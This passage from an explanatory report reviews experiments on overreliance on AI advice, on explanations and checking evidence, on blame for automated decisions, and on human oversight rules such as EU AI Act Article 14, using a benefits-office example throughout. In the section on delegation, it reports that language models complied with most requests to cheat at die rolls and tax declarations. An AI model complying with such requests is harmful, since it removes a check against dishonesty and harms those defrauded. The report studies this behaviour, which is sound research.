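Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could spot the mistake.

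In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares across. On the smallest mazes, they followed wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted path as without it, presumably because those mazes were easy to solve anyway. The path made no clear difference on the medium mazes either, although the researchers had predicted that it would. On the largest mazes, people followed wrong suggestions less often when the path was highlighted.

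The researchers then replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. People followed wrong suggestions more often with these directions than with the line, and about as often as when they had no explanation. Both explanations contained the same path, so the difference probably came from how hard each was to check.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. This feature is of little use to designers, because software has to detect a mistake before it can mark it, and software that detects a mistake should correct it.

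A further experiment with 114 people compared two ways of making a check worthwhile: a larger reward and an easier check. Everyone worked on the largest mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half the participants saw the highlighted path. The larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), and the path reduced it by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). These estimates come from separate statistical models and are on the models' scale, not in percentage points. Still, making the answer easier to check seems to have reduced overreliance more than multiplying the reward by 50 did. The experiment does not settle how the two approaches compare in an office, because a 50-cent bonus is a weak substitute for the prospect of explaining a wrongful refusal to a tribunal.

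Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. This is plausible, but mazes are also unusual because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Most explanations of AI advice describe what influenced the software, and a person can fully understand them without learning whether the advice is correct.

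### Explanations that did not reduce errors

Explanations of that kind have worked poorly in personnel selection. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Participants compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of requirements and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Some participants received advice, 75% of which was correct.

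The first two experiments compared advice labelled as a colleague's with advice labelled as an AI system's. The other three, with 791 students, tested explanations. Two used heatmaps, which coloured the words in a CV according to how much they influenced the AI's advice. The last used a bar for each requirement, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise.

| Correct decisions | No advice | Advice without explanation | Advice with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
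|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bar charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

The last two columns combine people who saw explanations with people who did not. In all three experiments, wrong advice lowered accuracy to about ten percentage points below what people achieved with no advice, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. Removing the time limit did not help either, so time pressure cannot be the only cause.

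The cost-benefit model explains the heatmaps fairly easily. A dark patch over "quality management" shows that the phrase influenced the AI's output, but the recruiter must still read the CV to see whether the applicant has enough experience. The bar charts are harder to explain. Cecil and colleagues expected them to expose some errors at a glance, for example when every bar was green but the AI rejected the applicant. Noticing that contradiction takes a couple of seconds, so if wrong advice often came with one, effort was not what stopped people from checking.

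The bar charts also affected confidence. People who received wrong advice without an explanation were less confident than people who received no advice, which suggests that they sensed a problem. Those who saw the charts with the wrong advice were more confident than people who received no advice, so the explanation may have removed a justified doubt.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an explanation can have opposite effects. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received AI advice, and 102 people also saw which features had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The model was 98% accurate on test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes.

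The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. But these people also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning correct answers more often. The explanations had no comparable effects on whether people used correct advice to fix their own mistakes.

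If this is right, an explanation can undermine an accountability feature on the same screen. The reviewer's notice makes the officer expect to answer for the refusal, while a well-argued explanation makes the refusal look like the software's decision. But Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, and they asked about trust and responsibility after the 12 cars. By then, people who had followed the AI had a reason to say it was competent and responsible.

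### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

The cost-benefit model assumes that people make these errors because they do not look at the evidence. If so, a designer can help by showing the officer the payslip. If officers see the payslip and still believe the software, a better display may not be enough.

Skitka designed three of the studies in her NASA report to separate these explanations. In her flight simulations, students could follow a wrong directive without looking at the gauges. The later studies used written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which the automated and non-automated information were equally prominent. Since nobody had to search for the contrary evidence, a preference for the automated information would mean that people were discounting the rest.

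The scenarios also tested whether people prefer doing something to doing nothing. An automated directive usually calls for action, so a person with that preference would follow it without particularly trusting the automation. The car scenario varied whether the computer recommended action or inaction, and the car and nuclear scenarios varied how risky it was to act. A benefits office could face the same ambiguity, because an officer who approves a refusal may be deferring to the software or may just want to close the claim.

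More recent evidence suggests that looking at the evidence is not enough. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw eight claims of the kind professional fact-checkers examine, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to see the documents the verdict was based on. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

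All but three people opened at least one evidence box, and 64% opened both boxes for every claim. They still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the right ones.

The researchers also varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage in words.

| | Explained the verdict | Explained the certainty | No explanation |
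|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |

People who were given no explanation opened far more of the evidence, but they did not use significantly fewer wrong verdicts. Opening a document is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has caught an error. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of the documents, so people who read them may have got the same information with fewer clicks.

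The researchers conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output, but their experiment cannot establish this because every participant had access.

In the pilot sessions, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People concentrated so heavily on the documents that they often ignored the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and asked instead whether to use the AI's prediction. Only five people took part in the pilots, and the researchers made both changes together, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the time limit. Even so, a benefits officer seems more likely to turn to the payslips when asked on screen "Is this claimant over the income limit?" than when asked "Accept this recommendation?"

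### Three ways to check generated text

A generated report can contain one false statement among many true ones, whereas a recommendation to refuse a claim is either right or wrong. The reader of a report therefore needs to compare each statement with its source. To help, a designer can provide the whole source, the relevant passages or an explanation.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. The 162 participants checked details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. These details included where a study took place, what it found and what it recommended. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers had used a language model to make the wrong answers plausible.

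Participants clicked a button beside an answer to see the supporting material. One group got the full article. Another got the three paragraphs that an ordinary search algorithm selected for sharing the most wording with the answer. The last group got an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
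| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Average time a check would save | 44 s | 48 s | 24 s |

The shares caught and accepted are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The last row uses the cost-benefit formula with the earlier figures of a 5% error rate and a 20-minute loss.

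The generated explanations were quick to read, but people who used them missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because they accepted nearly every right answer and right answers were more common than wrong ones. They were also about as confident in their own judgements as people in the other groups.

On these figures, only the passages save more time than they take (48 seconds against 33). The full article falls just short because it is slow, and the explanation because it reveals too few mistakes. The comparison is rough, since people would probably catch a smaller share of errors if only one answer in twenty were wrong, and the calculation ignores the 16% of right answers that people rejected after reading the passages. If each of those rejections wasted more than about 100 seconds, the passages would lose their advantage.

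The explanations may have done unusually badly because of how the researchers produced them. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had given that model the answer and asked it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Some explanations still included objections, but people were mostly reading arguments for the answer, which they took for an independent check. An explanation that gave the arguments on both sides might work better. Products in which one model writes an answer and then the reasons to believe it may still have the same problem.

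The passages can also mislead, because the search used the wording of the AI's answer. A wrong answer could bring up the paragraphs that most resembled it and miss the one that contradicted it. This matters most when the answer draws on several parts of a document. All three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A designer could show passages first and keep the full document one click away.

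The experiment doesn't show whether people would look at the material on their own initiative, because Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's answers for any article where the participant had opened too little of it. They also replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little.

### Links and uncertainty marks

People often do not look at evidence that is behind a link. *Show me the evidence* cites earlier experiments in which between 10% and 28% of people clicked on an AI system's sources, and about 7% did so for questions about health. In its own experiment, where people could open documents in boxes on the same page, nearly everyone opened at least one. The cost-benefit model would predict this difference, because opening a box takes less effort than leaving for another website, searching it and coming back. But the tasks also differed, and people asked to check facts are more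 likely to look at evidence than people who only want an answer.

All of these figures come from experiments, where participants know researchers are interested in their choices. Professionals may check answers more often than the participants did, because they have more at stake, or less often, because they have more answers to get through.

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make it quicker to check a statement against its source. AVA answers policy questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Each citation opens the relevant page with the passage highlighted. If the library does not support an answer, AVA declines to give one and explains why. During a five-month trial, more than 2,200 people in 116 countries signed up and entered 3,797 queries, fewer than two each on average.

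The researchers interviewed 20 users and found that they trusted AVA because it cited specific pages and because its material came from the World Bank. Only the citations let users discover that AVA has misread a source, and users have to open the cited page to do so.

Highlighting a passage saves the reader from searching for it, but also draws attention away from the rest of the page. If the benefits software highlights the total on the March payslip, the officer will find it quickly but may not notice the line above it labelled "arrears". Highlighting every line that makes up the total would be safer.

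Uncertainty marks can direct users to the outputs that most need checking. In the cost-benefit formula, a warning that a figure is doubtful raises its error probability and so justifies a longer check. Karnatak and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

Marks on doubtful figures are only as reliable as the software's estimate of its own errors. *Show me the evidence* paired high and low certainty equally often with right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage did not indicate which verdicts were right. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. An office should therefore compare the software's stated certainty with its actual error rate before showing that certainty to anyone. Even then, neither these marks nor confirmation boxes tied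 to a confidence score will catch mistakes that the software makes with high certainty.

Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help. Some participants found these explanations contradictory, perhaps because a typical one listed a passage that raised the AI's certainty and then two that lowered it.

### When a citation replaces checking

A citation is supposed to make a statement easier to check, but readers can also treat it as a sign that the statement is correct. They may assume that nobody would cite a page that says something else, or that somebody has already checked. This habit is reasonable with human writing, since authors who invent sources risk their reputations. It is less reasonable with text from language models, which can cite sources that do not exist or only partly support the statement.

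The cost-benefit formula shows how a link that makes checking possible could also reduce it. Suppose a footnote leads the officer to believe that the software is wrong on 1% of claims instead of 5%. Checking then seems to save less than ten seconds (0.01 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.16 minutes), so even a 30-second check no longer seems worthwhile.

There is little direct evidence for this effect, but several findings support it indirectly. Participants in *Show me the evidence* saw no information about who had written the documents, and some treated statistics as a mark of a respectable source. People who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw generated explanations trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did, although they did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the others trusted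 the articles or passages. Kim and colleagues, however, suggest that the presence of sources may make people think more carefully.

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched five graduate students question a chatbot about food and disease. Tables beside each answer showed the facts the chatbot had retrieved from a database of scientific findings. The researchers had tampered with the system, for example by swapping positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. They saw students trust evidence too much because it was structured, and struggle to follow a chain of facts from a food to a chemical to a disease.

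One of their examples shows how neat evidence can hide an omission. A user asks why spinach is good for gout. The table lists "gout" as a term the system recognised but has no row for spinach, which means the system never looked it up. Every row in the table is correct, so the user has to notice that the spinach row is missing.

In response, Lee and colleagues built a variant of the designs that hold advice back. Their interface presents the retrieved evidence before the answer. It also lets users trace each fact to a sentence in a scientific paper, remove irrelevant material and generate the answer again. Six people with food science experience tried it. They inspected evidence before revealing the answer and traced some discrepancies to their source. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that they caught more errors than they would have with the tables.

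Designers can discourage readers from treating a citation as proof by showing the source's words instead of a link, so that readers can see at once whether those words match the statement. They can also mark unsourced statements as clearly as sourced ones. Software can test whether a cited passage supports the statement and withhold the citation if it does not, although the test will make mistakes.

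On the benefits screen, the designer could replace the link to the payslips with images of the pay lines from the last three, placed next to "Monthly income: £2,150". The officer would see £1,400 in January, £1,400 in February, and £1,400 plus £750 arrears in March, and could compare them in a few seconds. The screen should show images rather than a summary by the same software, because software that mistook the arrears for regular pay would probably repeat the mistake in its summary.

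This display works because the payslip lists the arrears. If it gave only a total of £2,150 for March, and the employer's letter explaining the payment never reached the file, the officer would see a higher figure and no reason for it. Lee and colleagues describe this limit in their system, where users could not detect missing information unless it was in the retrieved evidence or they already knew it. The screen could at least show that pay rose by more than half in one month and that no document in the file explains why.

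## Matching responsibility to what the user can control

If the employer's letter about the arrears never reached the file, an officer could check every payslip and still approve a mistaken refusal. The officer's name would be on the decision, and an investigator might struggle to tell whether the officer had checked the file at all.

Accountability features are based on the assumption that users can affect the outcomes they answer for. When users can't, a feature may only determine who gets blamed.

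### How much a user adds

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) compared how users and onlookers assess a user's share in a decision. The study put 60 engineering students in pairs. One student played a factory inspector, accepting or rejecting items according to the height of a rectangle on the screen. Defective items tended to have taller rectangles, but the heights overlapped so much that an inspector working alone could be right only about 69% of the time. A red or green signal showed an automated aid's classification of the item. The other student sat behind the inspector and watched.

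Each pair worked through 100 items with an aid that was right 69% of the time and 100 with an aid that was right 87% of the time. The researchers then calculated the inspector's causal responsibility, meaning the person's own contribution to the decisions:

responsibility = uncertainty about the user's action given the aid's signal ÷ uncertainty about it without the signal

A user who always follows the signal scores 0%, and one whose actions are unrelated to it scores 100%. The formula measures the user's influence, not skill, so someone who ignored the signal and tossed a coin would also score 100%.

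| | Less accurate aid | More accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Items the aid got right | 69% | 87% |
| Items users got right with the aid | about 69% | about 81% |
| Users' responsibility if they used the aid in the best way | 69% | 12% |
| Users' actual responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Users' rating of their own responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the users' responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

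The second row is calculated from the published averages. Users with the more accurate aid would have done better by obeying every signal. The aid made 13 mistakes per 100 items. Users corrected four or five of these but added about ten of their own.

Douer and Meyer suggest that people who correctly feel they add little may interfere to be more involved. The experiment shows that people interfered, but not why. The inspectors knew that the better aid outperformed them, but they may not have realised how far they should defer to it. Being watched doesn't seem to have mattered, because users behaved almost identically in an earlier experiment without observers (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). However, the observers were fellow students with no power over the inspectors.

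The benefits officer is in a better position than the inspectors, who could check the aid's signal only against an ambiguous rectangle. In the researchers' model, from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the human share of responsibility falls below 20% when the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling cases apart, and rises as the person gets better at the task. Showing officers the pay lines therefore increases what they can contribute and what an office can fairly hold them responsible for.

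### How outsiders assign blame

Observers in the paired experiment saw less difference than users did between working with a good aid and working with a poor one. Douer and Meyer infer that a more distant observer, such as a manager, might blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. However, nobody in the experiment assigned blame. The researchers base this inference partly on their earlier study of a factory control room, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), in which managers held operators more responsible for failures than the model justified.

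*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* provides more direct evidence. People rated how responsible a driver, a partly automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

Merely having a supervisor also changes who people hold responsible. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible and more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They held others connected with the system less responsible when it was supervised.

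People do not always blame the human more than the machine. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which people judged the automated crash more harshly. Meier, Wylie and Laham offer a possible explanation in *Who's to Blame?* In three studies with 628 people, blame depended on who had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was the human or the machine.

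If that is right, an instruction to verify every recommendation changes who gets the blame. An officer who approves a wrong refusal has broken a rule, even if the workload made the rule impossible to follow. The reminders of responsibility in Kupfer's experiment did not increase checking, but they could still shift blame in this way.

### Moral crumple zones and rules on human oversight

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but can take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame likewise protects the system and the organisations behind it.

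A person who can veto an automated decision may still have little control over it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing, and they had too little training. Cummings does not say that anyone made the operators scapegoats, so the case illustrates lack of control but not misplaced blame.

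Green (2021) extends the criticism to law in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed the user's discretion to overrule the software, and the strictest required "meaningful" human oversight. He argues that under all three approaches, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty software look safe while shifting accountability from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline staff.

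Green's main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police acted on an incorrect facial recognition match. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use it. He accepts that the investigators could have looked for other evidence. Blaming them was reasonable, but because no one else was blamed, the decision to adopt the system went unexamined.

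The evidence for Green's first flaw is strong but not uniform. Police in London judged matches from another facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and in doing so treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Some of the designs tested with AI advice, such as having users make their own judgment first or showing them short passages from the source, also helped people catch mistakes. Green calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design.

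He goes further and argues that an agency should improve or abandon software that it does not trust without frequent human overrides. But software can be too unreliable to work alone and still help a person do better. Skitka's students got more events right with a faulty aid than without one. Before abandoning the software, an agency has to compare the results of the person using the software, the person alone and the software alone.

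The second flaw is harder to test. Leaders in Detroit used the human operator as a defence, and so did Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. We can't tell from these cases how often oversight rules lead agencies to buy software they would otherwise have rejected.

Green also shows how a rule can reward the wrong behaviour. Some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. If the benefits software is right on 95% of claims, an officer who makes no mistakes will agree with it 95% of the time. An officer who overruled it more often to look independent would repeat the inspectors' mistake.

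### Why someone must be able to correct the decision

A claimant who has been wrongly refused needs someone who will read the employer's letter, change the decision and restore the payments. If nobody has that job, the claimant may get only an explanation of what the software calculated. This is the best reason to keep a named person. Green himself notes that automated decisions often leave people without notice or a real chance to challenge them. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people affected by some permitted automated decisions the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

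Green's critique mostly doesn't apply to the person who hears appeals, because he defines human oversight as judgement at the moment the software produces its output. Someone hearing an appeal reviews the decision later, usually with the help of a complaint that points to the mistake. Naming the officer who approved the refusal doesn't by itself provide someone who can do this. A contact for appeals needs the power to reopen the claim, but need not have made the original decision.

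Appeals also miss errors that nobody contests. If the appeals officer sees only the software's recommendation and the same incomplete file, they may repeat the first decision. The fairness argument for a named person is persuasive, but how many mistakes that person corrects depends on their powers and the evidence they receive.

Green's proposed remedy is compatible with such a role. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the justification would have to pass public review. The director of the benefits office would have to show before launch that officers can catch miscounted income.

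### Setting a goal without spelling out the cheating

The officer may also answer for choices made by whoever configured the software. Cummings, writing about weapons, warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from what they do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested a similar idea with small sums of money in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

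Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, showing honesty, occasional cheating or constant cheating. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who delegated were very similar.

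| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A program using the participant's choice of examples | about 50% |
| A program pursuing the participant's choice of goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues suggest that cheating feels less bad when people don't have to spell it out, for example when they turn a dial towards profit instead of writing "if the roll is 2, report 6".

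The 15% figure is close to the 14% or so that random choices would have produced, because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers, so it did not depend on this way of counting.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, and participants' answers about their moral emotions were inconclusive. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. Plain language leaves plenty of room for vagueness, but by the writers' own account only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. The dial may have encouraged cheating as well as hidden it, because it presented profit as one of the goals.

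People writing instructions about die rolls did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked other people to. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%, a small difference. But across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with roughly 60% to 95%. Delegating to software can therefore remove a person who might have refused, though newer models may respond differently.

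Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group tries to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on both the task and the choices on the screen.

None of these experiments asked people to check advice, so they are weak evidence of whether the officer will open the payslips. They are more relevant to a manager who can set the benefits software anywhere between "accuracy" and "savings". The manager could cause valid claims to fail without writing "refuse valid claims". The log should record who chose the setting, and a reviewer should ask that person to justify it.

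### Naming someone else as accountable

The benefits screen could carry the notice "The analytics team is responsible for errors in this software." This might be fair to officers, but it might also make them check less. Kupfer and colleagues describe how people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, including with an automated system. Meier and colleagues found a similar trade-off among outsiders, who blamed one party less when they blamed the other more.

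The notice could also help, because an officer who doesn't expect blame for the software's mistakes has less reason to hide them. Neither prediction has direct experimental support here.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) have registered a study of this question, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. Participants will forecast product demand, most of them with help from an AI tool. The researchers will tell some participants that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an external analytics team monitors and corrects it. They will separately vary what participants learn about the tool's reliability.

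A second experiment will separate three things that the word "accountability" often combines:

- **Liability** is about who takes the blame for an error.
- **Auditability** is about whether someone monitors performance.
- **Contestability** is about whether users can challenge the AI's output.

On the benefits screen, these correspond roughly to the officer's name, the log and the option to reject the recommendation. Testing them separately could show which one makes people rely on advice more or less.

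The main measure is the weight that participants give to the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first forecasts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has given the AI's forecast a weight of 0.75. A high weight is good only if the advice is good, so the researchers will also measure forecasting errors.

The registry lists the study as ongoing until December 2027 and has no results yet. Each experiment is planned to have about 400 participants. The registry gives 10 January 2026 as the start of the intervention, more than two months before the study was registered, although the registration is presented as a plan made before data collection. The researchers should explain those dates when they publish.

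### Workers who answer to their clients

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Most dealt with clients, and 12 owned or had founded their business. If a client found a mistake in an AI-assisted document, these workers often had to handle it themselves.

They described a lot of checking. A law firm partner had a librarian compare legislation with official publications, and told staff to go back to statutes and parliamentary reports. A sales and marketing lead looked for sources "to defend what it has outputted" after finding that links from the AI led to missing pages. A printing firm's research and development lead used AI for analysis but would never let it make financial decisions alone.

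These workers had more control than the benefits officer because they could usually decide whether to use AI, consult other sources and discard a draft. Even so, some used AI for work they knew little about. A partner in a supply business, for example, used it to help write a proposal in a field where he had little experience. A trainer in the power sector warned against this, saying that outside your expertise "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

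The interviews make it plausible that people check more when they answer to a client and can reject the output, but can't establish it, because the researchers relied mainly on self-reports and had no comparison group. The interviews also took place from July to October 2023, when the tools were less capable, and included only people who used AI at least three times a week.

### What Article 14 asks for

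Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. It requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
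- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A separate provision, Article 26, tells organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

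Article 14 leaves designers to decide how to meet most of these requirements. It does not specify how long an officer should have for each claim, when the recommendation should appear or how many errors officers must catch. A supplier might try to satisfy the point about automation bias with a paragraph in the training manual. Training about such errors helped Skitka's students, but they still followed many wrong directives.

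For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. In Skitka's study, pairs who worked together made about as many errors as people working alone. Separate checks might result in fewer errors, as long as the second person does not see the first one's answer.

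### A practical test of control

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that a person can be formally responsible without being able to scrutinise anything. He recommends asking whether staff can realistically scrutinise the system under time pressure and whether they can use their right to override it in practice. His article is an opinion piece, but the Patriot case shows why both questions matter.

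Before putting an officer's name on a decision, a designer could check five conditions.

| Condition | Question about the benefits screen | Who should act if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can officers investigate doubtful claims and still meet their target? | The manager who sets the target |
| Information | Does the file contain what officers need to spot the mistake? | The designer and the records team |
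| Competence | Do officers know the rule on back payments and the software's usual errors? | Whoever trains officers and assigns claims |
| Authority to reject | Can officers change the decision before it takes effect? | The head of the office |
| No penalty for justified rejection | Have officers who rejected advice for good reasons avoided criticism and lower scores? | The manager who evaluates them |

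Whether officers have the time and authority to check claims should be judged by how the office works, because they may not have what the written policy gives them on paper. An officer who must handle 40 claims in a working day of seven and a half hours has about 11 minutes for each. If an ordinary claim takes nine minutes and a doubtful one takes 25, the officer can finish all 40 only if no more than five are doubtful. On a day with ten doubtful claims, the officer must miss the target or approve some without a proper check.

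To check the last condition, the manager could look up 20 rejections that a reviewer later upheld and see how the officers' performance scores changed. The protection should cover rejections that were reasonable on the evidence in the file, even if a later document proved the software right. It should not cover every rejection, because the inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment made things worse by overruling a good aid without good evidence.

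An officer who meets all five conditions can fairly be held responsible for approving the miscounted claim. If the employer's letter was missing and nothing in the file showed this, the office should ask why it was missing and not blame the officer. The decision letter can still name a contact for the claimant, provided that this person can add the missing evidence and reverse the refusal.

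## Testing whether users find the errors

An officer can have enough time, a complete file and the authority to reject a recommended refusal, and still miss an error in it, such as a miscounted back payment. To find out whether an accountability feature helps, an office has to show officers some recommendations that it knows are wrong and count how many they reject. It also has to count how many correct recommendations they reject, because a feature can increase both kinds of rejection.

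### A test in five steps

Suppose the benefits office wants to compare two interfaces. Interface A shows the officer's name and a log notice. Interface B adds the message "This software makes mistakes, and you will have to answer for any that you miss." Both interfaces and the results below are invented. The office could test them in five steps.

1. State the target behaviour. Officers should reject a recommendation when the documents contradict it and accept it when they don't. The office should also decide in advance how many wrongful rejections it would tolerate for each extra error caught.
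2. Place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among ordinary claims.
3. Assign officers to A or B at random.
4. Record every decision, the time it took, the documents opened and, if the design allows, the officer's answer before seeing the recommendation.
5. Repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use.

For the second step, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends finding the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then changing one thing. For example, an experienced officer could work out a claimant's income from the payslips, and the test team could then change the recommendation to what it would be if the software had counted the arrears as regular pay.

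The same procedure compares a neutral condition with an explicit audit. In the benefits office, a third group could be told to look for mistakes. If even this group misses the seeded errors, officers probably lack the information or knowledge they need, and making them feel more accountable is unlikely to help.

Each officer should use only one interface, because someone who gets used to opening payslips with B may keep doing it with A. The office should also show each test claim with a correct recommendation to some officers and a wrong one to others. Otherwise the claims with wrong recommendations might happen to be harder, a problem in Dratsch's experiment with radiologists.

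The record has to include every claim, even those on which officers saw no advice. Leaving out cases without advice can reverse a result, as it did in Kokje's face-matching experiment.

The fifth step matters because attention fades, as it did among the students in the app-store experiment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that researchers had rarely examined change over time. Twenty of the studies used novices, which is another reason for an office to test its own staff.

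### Two interfaces compared

Suppose each group of officers decides the same 200 claims. The software recommends refusing all of them, and 20 of those recommendations are wrong. Suppose also that officers who reject a recommendation always grant the claim, which is the right decision for those 20 claims and the wrong one for the other 180.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
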